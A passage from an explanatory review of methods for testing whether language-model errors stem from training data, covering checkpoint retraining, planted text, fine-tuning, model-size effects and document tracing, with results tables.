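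Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has stated a direct connection between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper lists shared training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. Agreement between three models is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results, and it doesn't show which shared feature is responsible.

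LLaMA and PaLM had undergone no post-training, which is much better evidence. Post-training can't have caused their errors, so it isn't necessary for either bias, though it could still make the biases stronger. GPT-3.5, the only tuned model of the three, had the largest gap in performance between items on which memory helps and those on which it misleads. McKenna and colleagues didn't test the same model before tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning widened the gap.

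*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a more informative design for studying cognitive biases, which are departures from rational choice. Earlier work had found stronger biases in tuned models but couldn't show whether tuning had created the biases or merely revealed them. In the newer design, researchers tune different pretrained models, each on more than one set of instructions. If models tuned on the same instructions develop similar biases, the instructions are the likely source. If each pretrained model keeps its own pattern whichever instructions it receives, the biases probably come from pretraining.

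Testing a base model is also less conclusive than it used to be, because pretraining may now include material that resembles post-training data, such as the questions in Olmo 3's second stage. Even a bias that clearly arises in pretraining could come from the text, the training task, the tokenizer or the architecture, so tracing it to pretraining does not establish that changing the text would change it.

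Researchers also commonly argue that frequency affects errors because errors decrease steadily as frequency rises. A few odd items can create a gap between two groups, but they are unlikely to produce a smooth trend over many levels of frequency. However, a confounder can also vary smoothly with frequency. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model because unknown confounders might explain the steady rise in accuracy they had found.

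A graded response is more convincing when frequency and the rival explanation predict different orders of accuracy, as they did for McCoy and colleagues' cipher shifts of 1, 2 and 3. McKenna and colleagues have no comparable evidence for their frequency bias, because they only compared premises clearly rarer than the hypothesis with premises clearly more common than it.

The final argument is that the training objective predicts both biases. A model that learns to match natural text should store individual statements and learn which words are common. If researchers make this prediction before seeing the results, they can't have invented the explanation to fit them. But other theories may predict the same results. For example, a model that knew that specific words entail general ones would also appear to rely on word frequency.

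Theories of hallucination have the same problem. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes two earlier kinds of explanation for why models state falsehoods. In the first, which includes the work of Kalai and colleagues, a model has to guess at arbitrary facts that it hasn't seen and can't infer. In the second, limited capacity forces a model to compress what it has learned, which distorts some of it. Both predict errors about obscure facts. A better test would use obscure facts that were definitely in the training text, where limited capacity could still cause errors but a lack of exposure couldn't.

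A prediction also gives a theory only weak support if the theory could have explained the opposite result. McKenna and colleagues found that common names lowered recall more than rare ones, and they attribute this to pretraining too. If common names had helped instead, pretraining would have been just as natural an explanation.

On balance, the evidence shows that neither bias requires post-training. Pretraining text is also the most likely source of the remembered statements, since a base model has almost nowhere else to learn that Google owns YouTube. The case for tracing the frequency bias to pretraining text is weaker because rarity is linked to meaning. The results don't show how much the errors from either bias would change if a developer edited the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues found that, even for a single fact, removing the relevant documents doesn't always prevent a model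 from learning it, and adding them doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's internal computations and see whether the error disappears. This can show how the model produces the error, which is a separate question from what data led it to do so.

*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) examines passages that GPT-Neo and Pythia models can recite from their training text. The researchers bypassed attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, in one part of the network or another and measured the effect on recitation. This kind of experiment can locate the computations that recitation depends on. But the researchers knew the passages were in the training text because they had taken them from the Pile, the public collection the models were trained on, and not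 because of anything they found inside the models.

Changing a model's internal computations is also a poor substitute for changing its training text. Elazar and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily erase the link between one subject and object from a finished model. Even if a researcher could find and disable the part of the network that produces the 20 in the handbook error, she still wouldn't know whether the model had learned the figure from another company's handbook, from thousands of pages about annual leave or from an example in post-training.

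## Checking the claim by changing the training data

To test directly whether the model misread the handbook because 15 was too rare in its training text, researchers would have to change that text, train a new model on it and ask it the handbook question again. For a large model, this would mean paying for pretraining twice, so researchers instead repeat only a short stretch of training, use small models, or plant their own text in a training run.

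### Retraining from a checkpoint

Nadkarni and colleagues give a general procedure for repeating part of a model's pretraining with some documents changed. It needs a model whose developer has published the training text in its original order, the checkpoints, and the state of the optimizer at each one. (The optimizer is the program that adjusts the model's weights, and it keeps a running record of recent adjustments.) They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

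1. Select test items that show the behaviour in question. To study how models learn facts, the researchers chose facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and went on getting right until a set later point, which excludes most lucky guesses.
2. In the text between that checkpoint and the one before it, find the documents that may have taught the model those items.
3. Edit those documents or swap them for unrelated ones. The researchers nearly always found a replacement with exactly the same number of tokens.
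4. Go back to the earlier checkpoint and train over the altered text, leaving everything else as it was, including the order of the other documents.
5. Do this several times with the altered text and several times with the original, and compare the target items with control items that the change shouldn't affect.

The first experiment used facts that link two names, such as France and its capital, Paris. The models had to pick the right answer from a list. The researchers replaced every document that contained both names from a target fact, which was between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the target facts fell in both models but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common answer to that kind of question. If the models had learned these facts only from the replaced documents, accuracy should have dropped to the baseline.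 Some of the learning may have come from earlier text, which the experiment did not change, or from chains of documents that connect the two names through a third.

When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models no longer learned the target facts. But this meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and, in two of the four cases, more than half of the tokens. Removing every page that mentions Paris or France, for example, would also remove a lot of text about cooking, football and history, so the model would lose much more than the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

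Accuracy on the control items hardly changed, which is some reassurance. However, the controls were all the other facts in the test, and the models had mostly either learned those already or not learned them yet. Facts that a model is only just learning may be easier to disturb. A stricter check would replace the same amount of text that mentions neither name and test whether accuracy on the target facts falls.

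The researchers also tried the reverse, bringing forward documents with co-occurrences from the next stretch of text. Accuracy rose on facts that the original model had learned only at the following checkpoint. The extra co-occurrences therefore helped the model learn these facts sooner, but the original model learned them anyway. Removing co-occurrences may likewise have only delayed learning, since each run lasted just 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and the models might have learned the missed facts from later documents.

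### Why identical runs differ

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to the way the work is divided among many processors. Computers round the results of addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if you add the fours one at a time, because each sum rounds down, but 1,010 if you add the fours together first. Processors don't always combine their results in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes can grow over hundreds of steps.

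A single retrained model can't show whether a change to the text had an effect, so the researchers trained five models on each version of the text in the experiment with pairs of names, and three on each version in their other experiments.

The repeated runs also showed a selection effect. In one experiment, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that the model had just learned to answer, so the original checkpoint scored 100% by definition. Models retrained on the unchanged text scored only 78.0% to 89.8%. Anyone who compared the altered models with the original checkpoint would have wrongly attributed this loss of 10 to 22 points to the alteration.

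### Swapping pronouns and removing retrieved documents

Editing a few words has fewer side effects than replacing whole documents. To study gender bias, the researchers used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked the model which person the pronoun referred to. They selected sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched the profession's stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then they found documents that mentioned those professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. The edits changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens.

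The bias shrank in both models for both male and female stereotypes, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which had started out more biased. Almost no other words changed, so the pronouns are a much more convincing cause than the names were in the larger deletions. The edit was still fairly imprecise, because the researchers didn't check whether each pronoun referred to the person with the profession. The larger model's results also rest on only 29 sentence pairs for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

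Exam questions often contain no pair of names to search for, so for three sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers ranked documents with two search methods. BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, while DPR compares numerical representations of meaning. The researchers then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

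| Model | Questions | Unchanged text | Without BM25's documents | Without DPR's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%, so the models still learned a good deal without these documents. They may have learned it from relevant documents that the searches missed, because neither search method is very accurate. The researchers had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents that each method found, and it judged that 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and the test.

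Removing BM25's documents lowered accuracy more than removing DPR's in every row, and GPT-5 also rated BM25's documents relevant more often. But BM25 tended to select longer documents. For MMLU and the larger model, the two methods selected about the same number of documents, yet BM25's made up 16.0% of the tokens and DPR's 9.7%. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from removing more text.

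### Setting a frequency from the start

Retraining from a checkpoint is one of several ways to test a claim about training data. They differ greatly in cost and in what they can isolate:

| Design | Training it needs | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a checkpoint | A few hundred steps per run | The effect of one stretch of text |
| Pretrain on altered text | A full run for each version of the text | The effect of a chosen frequency throughout training |
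| Plant known text | A full run, which can test thousands of texts at once | The effect of the number of copies |
| Fine-tune a finished model | A few thousand sentences | Whether a preference still responds to new text |
| Vary task frequency and model size | A full run for each combination | Whether the effect of frequency depends on size |
| Supply examples at test time | None | Whether access to examples helps |

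*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* is an early example of pretraining on altered text. The researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from English Wikipedia, put back a set number of those sentences, and trained copies of BERT on the result. In the first experiment, they trained nine models on data in which the singular and plural forms of each verb appeared equally often, from once each to 10,000 times each depending on the model. The more often a form appeared, the fewer agreement errors the model made on it.

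The second experiment kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. The more often the competing form appeared, the more errors the models made on the form whose frequency was fixed. In natural text, the effect of a form's own frequency is hard to separate from the effect of its frequency relative to its competitor, because a form that is common overall also tends to be more common than its competitor.

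The two effects also seem to arise in different ways. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's internal representations whether a verb form was singular or plural. The probes often failed for verbs that BERT had rarely seen, so BERT probably hadn't learned which of their forms were singular and which were plural. When the competing form was much more common, the probes did no worse, yet BERT still tended to predict the more common form. The handbook error could come from too little text about 15 days or too much about 20. Adding text about 15 might correct the error in either case, but cutting mentions of 20 would help only if there were too many of them.

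This design had few side effects. Putting the sentences back changed the size of the training text by less than 1%, and the models trained on the most and the fewest examples predicted missing words in other text almost equally well.

Kandpal and colleagues changed far more text to test whether the correlation they had found was causal. They grouped quiz questions by how many relevant documents each had, sampled 100 from each group, removed all the documents relevant to those questions from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, it did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because both models did badly.

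The removal cut C4 by about 30%, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but a general decline would affect those questions too. They could have estimated that decline from questions with similar document counts whose documents they had kept. A slight decline is unlikely to explain a large drop, so their causal conclusion is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

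### Planting known text

Adding text usually disturbs a corpus less than deleting it. For *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models to study memorisation. Some learned from ordinary web text, and others from the same text with additions such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers set the number of copies themselves instead of selecting texts that were already repeated, randomly assigning each addition to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with many copies therefore weren't systematically simpler or more famous than those with none.

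The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. All the planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The researchers also trained three models with just one kind of planted text each, and these gave much the same results, so the kinds hardly interfered with one another. The project took about 200,000 GPU hours, but other researchers can now use the finished models.

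In these experiments, the effect of a given number of copies, such as 64, depended on the size of the corpus and when the copies appeared in training. The same number had less effect in the larger corpus. The finished model didn't retain text planted only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when the text was planted only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout.

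Wei and colleagues know exactly which texts they planted, so they can use their models to measure how well behavioural signs of memorisation identify what was in the training data. The simplest test assumes that a text is more likely to have been in the training data if the model gives it a high average log-probability per token. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text scores higher than a similar text that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

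| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test identifies texts that appear 64 times almost perfectly but is close to useless for texts that appear once. Three more elaborate tests did little better on single copies, reaching 0.58 at most. If detection depends on a text's share of the corpus, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens correspond to about 750 in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. However, larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, so the threshold could be much lower.

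Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose one candidate in 20 was in the data, and the test flags 80% of the texts that were and 10% of those that weren't. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will flag 40 of the 50 that were in the data and 95 of the 950 that weren't. Only 40 of the 135 flagged texts, about 30%, will have been in the training data.

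A model that shows no sign of remembering a text may still have memorised it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave a Wikipedia passage a detectably higher probability after four copies, but it didn't reproduce passages word for word more often until there were 16. In another test, the researchers planted conversations in the training data. The model did little better than chance when asked which of ten descriptions fitted a given username. When given a description and asked for the username, it was right up to 34% of the time for conversations with 64 copies.

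These results are a reason for caution about using a model's answers as a record of its training data, as McKenna and colleagues did to estimate attestation. The Hubble experiments didn't test that method, but a model's "no" is probably weak evidence that a statement was absent from the training text. Matched test sets are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare averages. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised average accuracy on three of the tests, even though nobody could have reliably identified individual planted questions.

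### Fine-tuning a small model

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of new text, takes much less compute than pretraining. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used it in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* to study why English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but avoid "donated the library the books". According to one theory, people learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second would have worked just as well.

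The researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, and measured how much more surprising it found the unusual form than the usual one, in bits per word. For ten verbs, they made three sets of 5,000 sentences with different proportions of the two forms. They trained on each set with five random seeds:

- Tripling the frequency of the usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits.
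- Making the two forms equally common narrowed it by 0.43 bits.
- Tripling the frequency of the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29 bits.

The change was only 0.03 bits for ten control verbs, for which both forms appeared equally often. The extra training therefore didn't simply raise or lower the model's surprisal for unusual forms in general.

The third set of sentences is the reverse condition. If the model responded equally to an increase in either form, tripling the unusual form should have narrowed the gap by about as much as tripling the usual form widened it. Guo and colleagues interpret the difference as support for the theory that the usual form blocks its competitor. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-2's pretraining text already favoured the usual form, so one condition strengthened an existing preference while the other worked against it.

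Fine-tuning shows that a preference still responds to frequency, but, as Guo and colleagues point out, it doesn't recreate how the model first acquired that preference. It could also easily mislead a researcher investigating the handbook error. If a model read the page correctly after training on hundreds of pages that grant 15 days, the training would have repaired the error. But such training can correct errors with many different causes, so the repair wouldn't show that a shortage of those pages had caused this one.

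### The same frequency in models of different sizes

The effect of a given frequency also depends on the size of the model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters and added two invented tasks to the training text. Each task used pairs drawn from 100 randomly chosen tokens. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order and identify which token came first. The other was a form of addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock.

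Because the researchers invented the tasks, they could control how often each one appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. They trained the models on half of the possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising its examples.

Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did. The claim that doubling the examples in the training text would remove an error may therefore be true of one model but not another. A small model may still fail to learn the task with twice as many examples, and a large one may have had enough already.

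Huang and colleagues also kept the total number of examples the same and changed the spacing. They added one example to every batch, ten to every tenth batch, and so on, up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Small gaps made almost no difference, but with large gaps the model learned the task less well. They attribute this to ordinary text overwriting what a model has learned about the rare task before the next examples arrive. Larger models keep more of what they learn about the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that would have improved performance on the task, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter model they were almost independent of it.

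The researchers didn't test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. The experiment also can't show how often an ordinary skill, such as reading a number from a policy, would have to appear in the training data.

### Supplying examples at test time

Researchers who can't retrain a model can give it relevant examples when it answers. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tried this on grammatical minimal pairs with common and rare words. They built a store of text fragments, each linked to the token that came next. Whenever the model had to predict a token, the system found the 16 fragments most similar to the current context and combined their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

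final probability = 0.25 × probability from the examples + 0.75 × model's own probability

The experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller GPT-2 trained on 50 million words chosen to resemble what children hear. In GPT-2 XL, the examples cut the accuracy gap between common and rare words from 25 to 12 points for subject-verb agreement, from 24 to 19 for questions with words like "who", and from 48 to 25 for relative clauses. Most of the improvement came from sentences with rare words. Examples with the same grammatical structure helped most, while those similar only in meaning helped little.

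The original gaps are far larger than the 0.6 to 2.6 points White and Arase found with rare words. One possible reason is that Liu and Kim sorted existing sentences by word frequency, so the sentences with rare words may also have been harder in other ways. GPT-2 is also much older than the models White and Arase tested.

This kind of test is easy to run, but it measures the effect of having examples available, not the effect of the model's training history. The weights are the same with and without the examples, so the training is too. Sample pages might help the model read the handbook even if it had seen plenty of similar pages in training, so an improvement would not show that the training data lacked them. A lack of improvement would be just as hard to interpret, because the system might have retrieved unhelpful examples.

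### Tracing an answer to individual documents

Document tracing estimates which training documents contributed most to a given answer. The best-known methods, influence functions, use the model's gradients (the directions in which training would adjust its weights) to estimate how the answer would change if a document had counted for more or less. For the handbook error, tracing could identify a particular company's policy, which a researcher could then remove before retraining. However, Nadkarni and colleagues cite evidence that these methods sometimes find relevant documents no better than BM25 does, and can assign high influence to documents that don't contain the relevant fact. Tracing also can't easily test a claim about frequency, which is a property of the whole corpus. If a million pages each made 20 slightly more likely, no single page would have a noticeable influence, and a list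 of the ten most influential pages would not show what would happen if 15 had appeared as often as 20.

### Applying the results to large models

The experiments with OLMo 2 altered text within the first 6,000 steps of pretraining, when the models were learning quickly. The Hubble models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of their training, so an early change to the data may have little effect on the finished model. Larger models can also learn from rarer material, so an effect of frequency in a model with 1 billion parameters may be much weaker in one a hundred times as large.

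The retraining, planting and fine-tuning experiments also tested models without post-training, whereas the employee with the handbook is almost certainly using a model that has had it. Post-training could strengthen or weaken an effect of the pretraining text, just as it increased reliance on memory in some cases and reduced it in others in the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. To find out, researchers could pretrain one version of a model on the original text and another on the altered text, give both the same post-training, and ask them about the handbook. They can do this with a fully open model such as OLMo, but only the developer can do it with a commercial model whose data is private.
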